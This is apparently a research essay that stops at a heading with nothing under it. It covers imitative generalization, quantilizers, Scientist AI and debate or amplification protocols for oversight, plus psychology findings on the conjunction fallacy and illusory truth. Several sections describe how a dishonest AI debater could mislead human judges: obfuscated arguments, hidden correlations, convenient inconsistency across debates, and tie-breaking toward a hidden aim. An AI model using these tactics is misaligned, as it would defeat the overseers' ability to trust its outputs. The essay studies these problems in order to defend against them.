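The guarantee is worthless if misleading drafts are common. If one in 100 is misleading and q is 0.01, the bound allows every chosen text to mislead. A popular misconception could easily cause this, because many people would write it down and most would rate it as plausible. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition behind the method, which is that teachers may forget to penalize some failures but ought not to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. But they don't penalize a misconception they share, because they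 don't know it is a mistake.

Good texts can also be too rare for a quantilizer to find reliably. Suppose that one draft in 10,000 contains the insight needed for accurate forecasts. Even if the judge ranks all such drafts at the top, they make up a hundredth of the top 1 percent, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one only 1 percent of the time. Lowering q to 0.0001 could guarantee a good draft, but it also raises the harm factor to 10,000. If one draft in 100,000 is misleading, the quantilizer could then pick a misleading draft a tenth of the time. So the method is useful only if misleading drafts are much rarer than good ones.

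MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Building z through a series of edits raises a similar problem. If the search takes each of three edits from the top 1 percent, the three factors of 100 multiply, and the bound rises from 100 to a million. To keep the bound at 100, the search has to rank whole texts, which are harder for people to judge than small changes.

### Scientist AI

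*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. To counter Goodhart's law, the system would stay uncertain about how the world works, including what people intend, and act cautiously as a result.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which has two main parts. The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the data. The Explainer proposes other statements that might help explain it, as a proof sketch might help someone judge a mathematical conjecture. The Predictor also estimates how probable these are, and the system averages its answer over several sampled sets of them. Each explanation therefore counts in proportion to its estimated probability, and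 the most appealing one gets no extra weight.

This is close to imitative generalization with a full posterior, except that people don't supply the plausibility scores. Training pushes the Predictor towards the posterior and uses no signal that depends on the effects of releasing an answer, so it doesn't reward statements for persuading their readers.

The design also assumes less about the reliability of human writing than a quantilizer does. If an author claims X, the data record only that the author claimed it. The Explainer must then include "X is true" among the possible explanations, and the Predictor estimates its probability from all the evidence. The Predictor can therefore give a popular myth a very low probability of being true, even if the myth is very likely to appear in print. This works only if facts about the world explain what people write better than other causes do. Bengio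 and colleagues treat that as an assumption to test. They set requirements for separating claims from observations but do not give a finished algorithm.

They also answer the worry that a text might keep a familiar word but change its meaning. They argue that a statement with a hidden meaning should fit badly with its paraphrases and translations and with related measurements, so the extra complexity would count against the model. This seems reasonable when the evidence is varied, but it would help less with the diamond in the vault if every relevant measurement came from the same faulty camera.

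The averaging also requires the system's answers to be consistent with each other. Suppose it gives a drug a 70 percent chance of being safe when asked directly. When asked in steps, it gives a theory of how the drug works a 50 percent chance of being true, and puts the chance of safety at 80 percent if the theory is true and 20 percent if it is false. Those answers imply a 50 percent chance of safety, so the estimate a user gets depends on how they divide up the question. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current frontier models, which have had no training of this kind, already avoid such contradictions. Avoiding them would be an improvement, but even full consistency would not guarantee accurate estimates.

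Much therefore depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior or too little data can make even the exact posterior wrong. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a problem this large. They also set aside the possibility that someone could design the prior or select the data to steer the results. Training without a human judge removes one target for persuasion, but the judge's replacement may not rate explanations any better.

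Their main safety theorem has the same form as the quantilizer bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

At each level of training loss, some share of randomly initialized Predictors is dangerous, and R is the largest of those shares. C is the most that training can multiply such a share. A quantilizer's designer sets the corresponding factor by choosing q, whereas Bengio and colleagues have to argue that C is small, on the grounds that nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm. The theorem covers only harm that requires many coordinated errors, so it doesn't apply to honest mistakes, such as a falsehood that gets in because the data never tested it.

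### Choices that the score leaves free

Even a perfectly accurate score can leave many texts tied, and whatever writes the text then chooses among them. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) consider an AI that gives research advice. Each piece is sound, but the AI consistently fails to mention something the researchers have overlooked. If a powerful model with aims of its own wrote z, it could likewise break every tie in its own favor.

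One remedy is to sample solutions in proportion to their reward, so that a hidden preference can't influence which one is chosen. Pfau and Irving point out that exact sampling is probably intractable, and that approximate sampling can be random in ways that don't matter. Sampled programs could have different variable names but the same security flaw, and sampled background texts could have different wording but the same false claim.

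They propose instead a game in which Bob secretly picks a test for some kind of bad output, and Alice writes an output without seeing the test. Alice wins if her output passes. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can write one that passes and scores about as well. With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to choose at random among all the high-scoring outputs, because any habit would give Bob something to test for. If every bad output also has a good one nearby with a similar score, at least half of her outputs will be good.

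A commenter objected that Bob could also test for good behavior, which would push an honest Alice into behaving badly half the time. The reply was that most of Bob's tests against an honest Alice would concern harmless details, and that the game would make it hard for a dishonest Alice to serve the same hidden aim on every task. This is useful for a system that answers thousands of separate questions, but less reassuring when people apply a single background text to all of them, unless researchers run the search many times and compare the results. The game also deals only with ties or near-ties, so the search would still select a false clause that people find 3 nats more plausible than the truth.

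### What restraint costs

The same commenter preferred to keep the AI's output close to what a person would have written. A model learns to imitate how people continue half-finished work, and training penalizes the AI for departing from that model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely the AI is than the imitative model to produce each output.

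Such a penalty is a weaker restraint than a quantilizer with a similar limit on divergence. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer's divergence is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. But an AI restricted only by a limit of 4.6 nats could take a text that people write once in a million times and produce it a third of the time, since this would be a divergence of about 4 nats. The quantilizer would produce that text at most once in 10,000 times.

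The reply to the commenter was that staying close to people ties the system to human ability and requires a steady supply of human work. This is a serious drawback for imitative generalization, which is meant to give people lessons from a record they could never read. Suppose a useful z has to get 20 independent quantities right, and someone who hasn't seen the record has a one-in-ten chance with each. Only one draft in 10²⁰ would get all 20 right. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will almost never find such a draft, and making q small enough to find one would leave the quantilizer without a meaningful guarantee.

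Sampling from the posterior avoids this problem in principle. A text that gets all 20 quantities right is about 46 nats less probable under the prior, but a large record can easily provide enough evidence to outweigh this. However, the system can't give the text any weight until it has been found, and finding it takes a powerful search. In Scientist AI, the Explainer does this search.

The gap between z and human writing may be even wider. About a year after his original post, Christiano wrote that z would probably have to reflect the structure of the neural network it competes with, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Irving's similar view that z is likely to end up as the network's weights. If they are right, a distribution of human-written texts would give such a z almost no probability.

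Taylor suggested a partial solution: limit a quantilizer's impact in one chosen domain and let it act more freely elsewhere. For z, this might mean fitting the well-tested numbers freely to the data and taking only the untested claims from what people would write. This would work best for claims that stand alone. A general rule, such as the one for recognizing huskies, is harder to assign to either group because the data test only some of its uses.

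## Theory of assisted judging: can debate or amplification score a large text?

Sampling, quantilizing and maximizing all need a plausibility score. Christiano hoped that debate or amplification could produce one for a text the size of a library. In both methods, people judge small pieces of text, and a rule must combine those judgments into a score for the whole text.

*Learning the smooth prior* (2022), published by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, discusses what that rule might be. Most of it comes from notes that Geoffrey Irving, who came up with debate, wrote at DeepMind in January 2021, and from an exchange between Irving and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher.

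### Splitting the text down to one sentence

Shah thought an ordinary debate could score z. In his example, one debater says z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the other says 10⁻²⁴. Probabilities this small are normal for a long text. If a thousand independent claims are each 95 percent likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

The debaters cut z into two halves, z₁ and z₂, and apply a basic rule of probability:

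P(z) = P(z₁) × P(z₂ | z₁)

Both give the first half a probability of 10⁻¹³. For the second half, assuming the first is true, one says 10⁻¹⁷ and the other 10⁻¹¹. They therefore disagree only about the second half, so they split that, and continue until they disagree about a single sentence. One of them might then say that "a husky is a type of dog" has a probability of 0.99 given everything else in z, because it has that probability on its own and nothing else in z changes it much.

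This is very economical. Ten rounds of halving reduce a thousand sentences to one, and forty rounds do the same for a trillion words.

However, debaters who disagree greatly about a whole text can disagree only slightly about each sentence. The two debaters differ by a factor of a million, or 13.8 nats. Spread over a thousand sentences, that is about 0.014 nats each, so the judge might have to decide whether a sentence has a probability of 0.990 or 0.976. A debater could be badly wrong about z without making a claim about any one sentence that a person would recognize as a mistake.

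### Four huskies and a tomato

Irving had a different objection. He pictured z as a network that produces statements on request, and considered four statements describing a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog in slightly different words, each with a probability of 0.9. They are almost certainly all true or all false, so their joint probability is also about 0.9. If the network adds that tomatoes are usually red, which is unrelated but also has a probability of 0.9, the joint probability falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Treating all five statements as independent would give 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

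The mistake grows with the number of rewordings. A hundred versions of the husky statement should lower the text's log-probability by about 0.1 nats, but a judge who treated them as independent would lower it by 10.5 nats, making the text seem more than 30,000 times less probable than it is.

Sorting the statements into groups would not solve this, because a network can move from huskies to tomatoes in small steps. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, who had a language model generate sentences along a path between two given sentences. Neighbouring sentences usually had similar content, and nearly all were grammatical. So a statement can have far more closely related statements than a person could consider, with no clear point where they stop being related. One of Bowman's paths also contained "i can't do it" right before "i can do it". If z includes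 both a statement and its opposite, z has probability zero, however good the rest of it is.

Shah's method can handle rewordings in principle, because the second husky statement adds almost nothing once the first is given. The difficulty is the debater's claim that nothing else in z matters. Shah considered this a normal subject for debate, since the opponent could quote any passage that did matter. If this required a special assumption, he suggested, debates about ordinary questions would require it too.

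Irving replied that a method people can check may exist for some questions and not for others. He had thought about what these debates would look like and still didn't know, which he took as evidence that such a method might not exist, or would at least take work to find. His caution seems justified, because quoting a passage settles the matter if that passage changes the probability a lot, but a thousand passages might each change it a little.

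### Lying with statistics

People judge large bodies of claims, such as the contents of a book. Irving thought they do this by choosing a few claims whose relationships are simple enough to think through. If a debater chooses the claims instead, the debater can "lie with statistics". For instance, showing the judge claims that look independent but are not makes the whole seem less probable than it is.

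A debater who wants a text z to win would instead present its independent assumptions as aspects of one idea. If z makes forty such assumptions, each with a probability of 0.9, they should lower its log-probability by 4.2 nats. Presented as one idea, they might lower it by only 0.1.

Irving describes a related trick that works when a debate covers only part of a long chain of statements. Suppose an event has a hundred rival explanations, of which at most one can be true, and a debater gives a probability of 5 percent to whichever one is under discussion. The judge of any one debate would see nothing wrong, but the probabilities add up to 500 percent. Irving thought that a working version of imitative generalization would have to sample explanations from the whole range and detect that the total was too high, which ordinary debate doesn't do.

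### The n-way assumption

Irving hoped that scoring z might not require anyone to consider all its statements together. He made what he called the n-way assumption, that the joint probabilities of every group of n statements determine the probability of the whole text. This holds for some mathematical objects, such as Gaussian processes, where n = 2 is enough because the joint distributions of every pair of points determine the joint distribution of all the points.

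It isn't true in general. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this with a four-sided die. One version of the example compares two sets of claims about a single roll:

| Claims about the roll | Probability of each claim | Probability of each pair | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

A roll of 1 makes all three claims true in the first set, but no roll does in the second. A judge who checked every claim and every pair would find the same probabilities for both sets. A judge who then assumed independence would answer 1/8, which is wrong for both sets.

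Larger groups have the same problem. For example, ten facts might each behave like a coin toss, except that the number of true ones is always odd. Any nine of them look like independent tosses, but the ten can never all be true. A debater who knew this could defend the set honestly at every step that involves nine facts or fewer.

The same difficulty arises when developers combine many research results into one estimate of whether a new AI system is safe, a case that Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). The results in a group can depend on each other even if no two of them are correlated, like the claims about the die. The paper concludes that existing methods, including debate, can't properly recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated. Asking an AI to pick out the few most important results would make the estimate easier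 to calculate, but people would then have to trust the AI's choice. A judge who sees only a few key claims from z must also trust the choice of those claims.

### How much error is tolerable?

Shah pointed out that if the n-way assumption is only approximately true, a sufficiently capable AI will eventually find a deceptive argument that exploits the difference. Researchers might show that no such arguments exist, find a way to block them, or decide that a slightly wrong prior does no harm in practice. They might also keep increasing n as AI systems improve, so that deceptive arguments stay hard to find.

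Irving preferred a weaker form of the first answer, though he wasn't sure the scheme would work at all. He compared the problem to computer arithmetic. Computers round numbers, but for a well-designed calculation, mathematicians can prove a limit on the resulting error, and no one, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds it. If researchers understood how the n-way assumption fails, they could similarly allow a fixed margin for error that wouldn't have to grow as AI systems became more intelligent. Shah agreed.

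This is a good reply, but a fixed margin helps more with some claims than with others. In an earlier example, a false clause lost 0.5 nats for every known case it affected. If the score could be wrong by at most 10 nats, about 20 such cases would be enough to expose any falsehood. But if a clause affects no known case, there is no evidence to offset even a small error in the score. The margin therefore helps least with untested claims, which have to be judged on plausibility. Nobody has yet shown how large the margin would be.

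In a later comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving wrote that he couldn't see how people could interpret statistical knowledge without this kind of simplifying assumption. Safety would then depend on the remaining errors being smaller than the available margin, or on restricting an AI to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

### Checking one debate against another

Barnes counted cross-examination, which means questioning a saved copy of a debater, among the possible safeguards. It can catch inconsistency within a single debate.

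Irving used an example from the economist Tyler Cowen to show what this misses. Suppose economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A debater could defend stimulus in one debate and a higher minimum wage in another, giving whichever answer about supply was convenient, and neither debate would contain a contradiction.

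Hubinger suggested cross-examining a copy of the debater from before it saw any question. An opponent could then point out that the same system would have said something incompatible in a different debate. This would make it harder for the debater to invent new facts about supply in each debate, and would also help with the hundred explanations that each get 5 percent.

As Hubinger acknowledged, it works only if the opponent can show the contradiction to a person. The ten facts contradict each other only as a group, and a contradiction spread over ten thousand passages might have no short summary. The method also would not expose a falsehood that the debater repeats consistently. For example, a text that always uses "diamond" to mean an image of a diamond could give the same answers in every debate.

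### What unlimited debaters can prove

The general theory of what debate can establish began with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which showed that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can get correct answers to any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time.

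*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the judge needs to read very little. Alice writes down the result of every step in a long calculation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to learn which step Bob means and three to check it.

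But both proofs assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the wrong step if there is one. Finding that step may be the hardest part for real AI systems.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which people played the debaters. The debaters knew a lot of physics and argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less. To qualify, judges had to answer five out of five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

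The researchers changed the rules whenever a dishonest player found a way to exploit them. At first, for example, the player with the better-looking answer won. If something had a 98 percent chance of being true, a player could claim 99.99 percent and win 98 percent of the time, so the researchers switched to a score that rewards accurate probabilities. They also noticed a small version of Irving's problem. An honest player might know that claims A and B can't both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each a probability of 50 percent doesn't show that they conflict, so under the new rules players gave the probability of B assuming that A is true. This works well for two claims, but in a long text the probability of the last claim would depend on thousands of earlier ones.

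One dishonest tactic survived all the changes. Suppose a player has to defend a false conclusion, F. The player picks some claim A that has about an even chance of being true and that nobody present can settle, and then argues for two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these statements is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The player then defends both statements in the same way, using new claims. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 parts, of which one is false. The opponent knows that F is false and that the argument must contain a mistake, but can't say where. A judge who checks one part at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding the false one.

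This is an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. These arguments did not look suspicious, because honest arguments about the same problems were also long and depended on many steps. For each of two honest arguments, the players wrote out about 30 steps and had still covered less than half of it. To reach the right verdict, a judge would often need to be at least 99 percent sure about a single step, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

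The honest and dishonest cases look alike to the judge. In both, one side presents a long argument, the other says it probably contains a mistake, and nearly every step that anyone checks turns out to be fine.

Amplification is also vulnerable because, as Barnes explained in the comments, someone can split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer. The resulting tree may look just like a good one, and telling them apart can require expanding the whole tree.

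This creates a circularity for imitative generalization. Barnes and Christiano thought that debate suited step-by-step reasoning but not knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in many examples. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule that seems reasonable in advance and worked on all the training data. A judge can't confirm during a debate that the rule worked without going through all the data. Imitative generalization was supposed to fill this gap, because its data term checks the rule against the data once and for all. But someone still has to decide whether the rule seems reasonable in advance, and if the rule is part of a text too large to read, the plan is to use debate to decide.

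### Prover-estimator debate

Barnes and Christiano still trusted arguments short enough to check completely and robust arguments, which are wrong only if many of their steps are wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea of robustness into a new protocol.

Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable the various combinations of true and false subclaims are, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob has put too high or too low, and breaks it up in the next round. In each round, she gains points if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous ones in the direction she predicted, and loses points if the contradiction is in the other direction. The stakes rise every round, and a human judgment replaces Bob's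 estimate in the last one.

Suppose Alice uses an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob can reject her conclusion without locating the mistake by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and giving each a 90 percent chance of being true. To score well, Alice has to pick a subclaim that he has badly misjudged. She will probably pick a true one, for which he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same thing in the next round, he will be off by about one percentage point.

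Bob could also abuse this freedom by expressing slight doubts about every part of a good argument. The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the following holds for every small probability ε:

if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong

For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to change the result. The conclusion can therefore be at most four times as likely to be wrong as a single study, so ρ is 4.

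With d levels of subclaims, and a small allowance η for Bob's imperfect estimates, the main theorem has two parts:

honest Alice's expected reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any Alice's average reward ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The first line requires Alice to have a stable argument and to know the answer to every subclaim in it, and it can fail on a small share of questions. The second holds even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated, and Bob needs only moderately more computing power than she does, so she has to be right almost every time to earn the full reward. But Bob's work grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, by a factor of about a billion if there are ten, so the method is practical only for a few.

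The current version, from July 2026, corrects an error in the original theorem, which defined stability using conditional probabilities. A true conclusion still loses if all the arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people should distrust an argument that depends on the exact way many vague judgments fit together.

### Is a background text stable?

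The claim that everything in z is true is as unstable as an argument can be, because one false sentence makes it false. With ten subclaims, each with a small chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be ten times as large, so ρ is 10, the highest possible value.

Suppose 1,000 claims are arranged in three levels, each splitting ten ways. Training needs roughly ρ³ debates before it gets a useful signal. That is 64 debates if ρ is 4, but 1,000 if ρ is 10, or one per claim. For a plain list of claims that all have to be true, the protocol saves nothing over checking each one.

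Better rules for the debate are unlikely to help. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob either picks one to examine or shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors in them, in which case she loses. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her and she is wrong about the majority, Bob has about a one in four chance of catching a false claim by picking one of the 66 at random. If she says that only 50 support her, a single error would overturn the result, so Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

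Their protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because it works for each individual question instead of on average, and because honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box and can only ask people questions and record their answers. So if the best way to defend z is a list in which every item has to be true, avoiding the difficulty requires assuming something more about how people judge.

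It might be better to debate the score than the truth of every sentence. The score is a sum with one term for each claim, given the claims before it. Suppose Alice says that a text of 1,000 claims scores at least −100 nats, and her figures for the claims add up to −80. If the true total is below −100 and no figure is too high by more than 0.1 nats, at least 200 figures must be wrong, so Bob could find one in about five random tries. The 20-nat gap is in effect Irving's margin for error, and it makes Alice's argument stable.

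That would be progress, but it wouldn't answer Irving's original objection. Each figure is the probability of a claim given everything before it, and at the end of the debate a person has to judge whether one of these figures is right. These protocols can help find a bad figure among thousands, but they rely on the judge to recognize it.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single AI that has to prove its answer to a checker. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing stronger AI systems should centre on learning, whereas earlier work mostly studied which answers a judge could certify in principle. This matters for z too, because training may not find a good strategy for an honest debater even if one exists.

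### When judges share a mistake

So far, the proofs have mostly assumed that people answer small enough questions correctly. People are not that reliable, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors.

Irving addressed this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for the UK AI Security Institute. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that no one knows which ones. In the debate, Bob tries to refute Alice's argument, and he may choose up to that fraction of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument survives every possible replacement.

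Bob can't write down such a set for all possible questions, so Irving suggests saving a copy of him at the start, called Cliff. Whenever a question reaches the judge, the debate organizers ask Cliff whether to reject the answer. They also test Cliff on random questions to make sure his rejections stay below the limit. The drawback is that Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance.

The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer nearly every debate towards the questions people get wrong. Irving recognized that a low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't make debate safe. The reasoning behind quantilizers suggests a partial remedy, which is to limit how often each question comes up in debates. If no question came up more than 100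 times as often as in ordinary life, an error rate of one in a thousand could rise to at most one in ten. However, training a debater to win rewards it for exceeding such a limit.

A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that researchers could sometimes get better answers by giving more experts more time. They could also raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little, a method described in the reply as "not amazing". This method sets ε near the highest value at which the system still makes useful progress, but people's real error rate may be higher.

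Another commenter worried that Bob could reject every answer relevant to the subject, because any one subject is a tiny part of all possible questions. If z concerns a rare disease, for example, Bob might be able to reject everything people say about it, and Alice could never win, even with the truth. But if ε is too small to cover the disease, it is also too small to cover a misconception that all doctors share about it. The protocol requires errors to be spread thinly across many subjects, but shared misconceptions tend to cluster.

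### Showing each judge very little

Christiano had an older idea, security amplification, for protecting judges from manipulation. Most people could probably be misled by some sufficiently skilful speech, so security amplification divides the speech among many judges who each see only a few words. An attacker would have to find fragments that mislead several judges separately and still combine to produce the wrong verdict. Christiano hoped that this would be much harder, and that repeated rounds of amplification could make it harder still.

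For z, this should help against text that persuades by building up a mood or a long chain of half-truths. It would help less against the advice that good forecasters trust their first impressions, because that advice fits in a fragment. It wouldn't help against a common misconception, because people already believe it.

It also makes the joint-probability problem worse. A judge has to see all three claims about the die together to notice that they contradict each other. A judge who sees only two at a time is harder to manipulate with rhetoric, but can't notice the contradiction. Larger fragments would reveal more of these connections but leave more room for persuasion, and there is no theory yet of what size would be best.

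### What a proof would guarantee

Barnes told Filan that formal results about debate might take the form of a conditional statement: if people make mistakes at a certain rate, and dishonest debaters can find those mistakes at a certain rate, then the method works to a certain extent. The definition of stability gives a simple version. If judges are wrong about the smallest claims with a probability of at most δ, the error can grow by a factor of ρ at each of the d levels above:

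probability that the final answer is wrong ≤ ρ^d × δ

With three levels and a ρ of 4, judges who are wrong once in a thousand judgments produce a wrong final answer at most 6.4 percent of the time. If ρ is 10, as it is for a list of claims that must all be true, the limit is 100 percent, which is no guarantee. For the limit to be 1 percent, the judges could make no more than one mistake in 100,000 judgments.

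We can derive the factor ρ^d mathematically, but we have to measure δ by studying people. The relevant δ is their error rate on the claims a trained debater would choose to show them, which may be much higher than their error rate on claims picked at random.

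## Psychological experiments: what makes a claim seem probable

Any guarantee for debate depends on how often people misjudge claims. Psychologists have measured several such errors closely, and some are caused by features of a text that a search could easily add.

### Extra detail

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an invented woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The researchers asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 percent of the students chose the second answer, which cannot be more probable because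 every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman think people answer such questions by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match. When the researchers left out the sketch and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right.

Knowing the subject didn't help. The researchers asked 103 hospital doctors to rank, by likelihood, the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. On average across the problems, 91 percent judged a rare symptom, such as partial paralysis, less likely than the same symptom combined with a common one, such as shortness of breath.

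A plausible cause has a similar effect. At a 1982 congress on forecasting, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in the following year. One group put the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14 percent. Another group put the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47 percent. Tversky and Kahneman found that an added cause or motive tends to raise the estimate if it explains the event, seems fairly likely and wouldn't have come to mind unprompted.

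### Is it only the wording?

One objection is that someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to the longer statement may take it to mean that she is not a feminist, which would make the popular answer sensible. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to rule this out. They reworded the short statement to explicitly cover both possibilities, feminist or not, and 57 percent of 75 students still rated the longer one as more probable. In the medical study, 60 of the 62 doctors they asked said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

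An experiment with dice avoided the words "probable" and "and". The die had four green faces and two red ones, and students would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does, but 65 percent of the students who played for real money chose the longer one, which has a higher proportion of green.

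Wording matters more in other problems. In a question about a health survey, 65 percent of 147 students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Only 25 percent made this mistake among students who instead estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11 percent among those who first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

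The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that counts eliminate the conjunction fallacy and that ambiguous language causes most of it. He and Kahneman tested their disagreement in an adversarial collaboration (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated that work with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the fallacy for Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation, but they found no fallacy for a second character, James. FORRT, which records replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

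Training in statistics helps when the two statements about Linda appear side by side. On a rating scale that presented them this way, 82 percent of undergraduates made the mistake, compared with 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. When the statements were mixed into a list of eight, 85 percent of doctoral students in decision science got the order wrong, about the same share as among undergraduates. The doctoral students knew the rule but apparently didn't notice that it applied. A reader of a long background text would rarely see a claim next to a shorter version of itself.

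### What detail does to the plausibility score

For a coherent judge, adding an uncertain claim lowers the probability of the whole description. Suppose that if relations were suspended, there was an even chance that Russia had also invaded Poland. Mentioning the invasion should then lower the log probability by 0.7 nats. In the forecasters' estimates, it raised the log probability by 1.2 nats, an error of 1.9 nats from one clause.

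Once z contains a claim that helps with the known data, a search could therefore raise z's score further by adding a cause for that claim. A false cause that reduces the fit by 0.5 nats on each known example it affects, as in the earlier illustration, would still raise the score if it affected two examples.

A simple rule would partly help: when one candidate text is the same as another plus an extra claim, the software could cap the longer text's plausibility score at the shorter one's, however people rate them. This would not help when an edit replaces a dull claim with a vivid one, because neither text then contains the other. Tversky and Kahneman regard the conjunction fallacy as only a symptom of a wider tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever fits a stereotype or comes easily to mind.

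Tversky and Kahneman also raise a problem for the idea of a reflective prior. They call a judgment a fallacy only if most people who make it would accept, after an explanation, that they should have known better. When they showed 24 doctors their own conjunction errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. That suggests careful thought would remove the error. But Tversky and Kahneman doubt that people have a coherent set of beliefs underneath their mistakes. They quote, and disagree with, the statistician Dennis Lindley's view that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". If they are right, careful thought may show people that the longer statement can't be more probable, but not how probable either statement is. The reflective prior might then depend on the order in which someone thinks about the questions.

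### Repetition and ease of reading

People also tend to believe a statement more if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a set of statements and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings are normally distributed, an average repeated statement would get a higher rating than about 64 percent of new ones.

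This estimate includes a correction for small studies, which tended to report larger effects. The correction was needed because an earlier review had found that 96 percent of studies of the effect reported significant results. Many laboratories have replicated the effect, but its size varies a lot. It was 0.41 for ordinary statements such as trivia and 0.17 for news headlines.

The leading explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth. If this is right, clear and familiar wording should also make a claim more believable, whether or not the claim is true. If repetition instead works by strengthening the links between the ideas in a statement, as a rival theory proposes, such wording alone might have less effect. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between repeating a statement word for word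 and paraphrasing it.

That last result matters for z because restating a claim in different words, as in the four husky statements, should hardly lower a text's score. If repetition also makes the claim more convincing, the text could gain from it. Labellers might see the same claims repeatedly even if no single text repeated them, because a search that makes small edits produces many candidates that share most of their sentences. No study in the meta-analysis examined this kind of search, so the size of the gain is unknown.

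The effect depends heavily on how people first read a statement. It was 0.47 when participants just read the statements, but only 0.10, and not clearly different from zero, when they judged whether each one was true. Labellers who score plausibility would be making that kind of judgment, which might protect them, although Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the protection fades after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Signs that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average, so people believed it less than a new statement. Feedback seemed to work better than a simple label, though only a few studies compared them. Nobody would know what feedback to give on an untested claim in z.

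### How much knowledge protects

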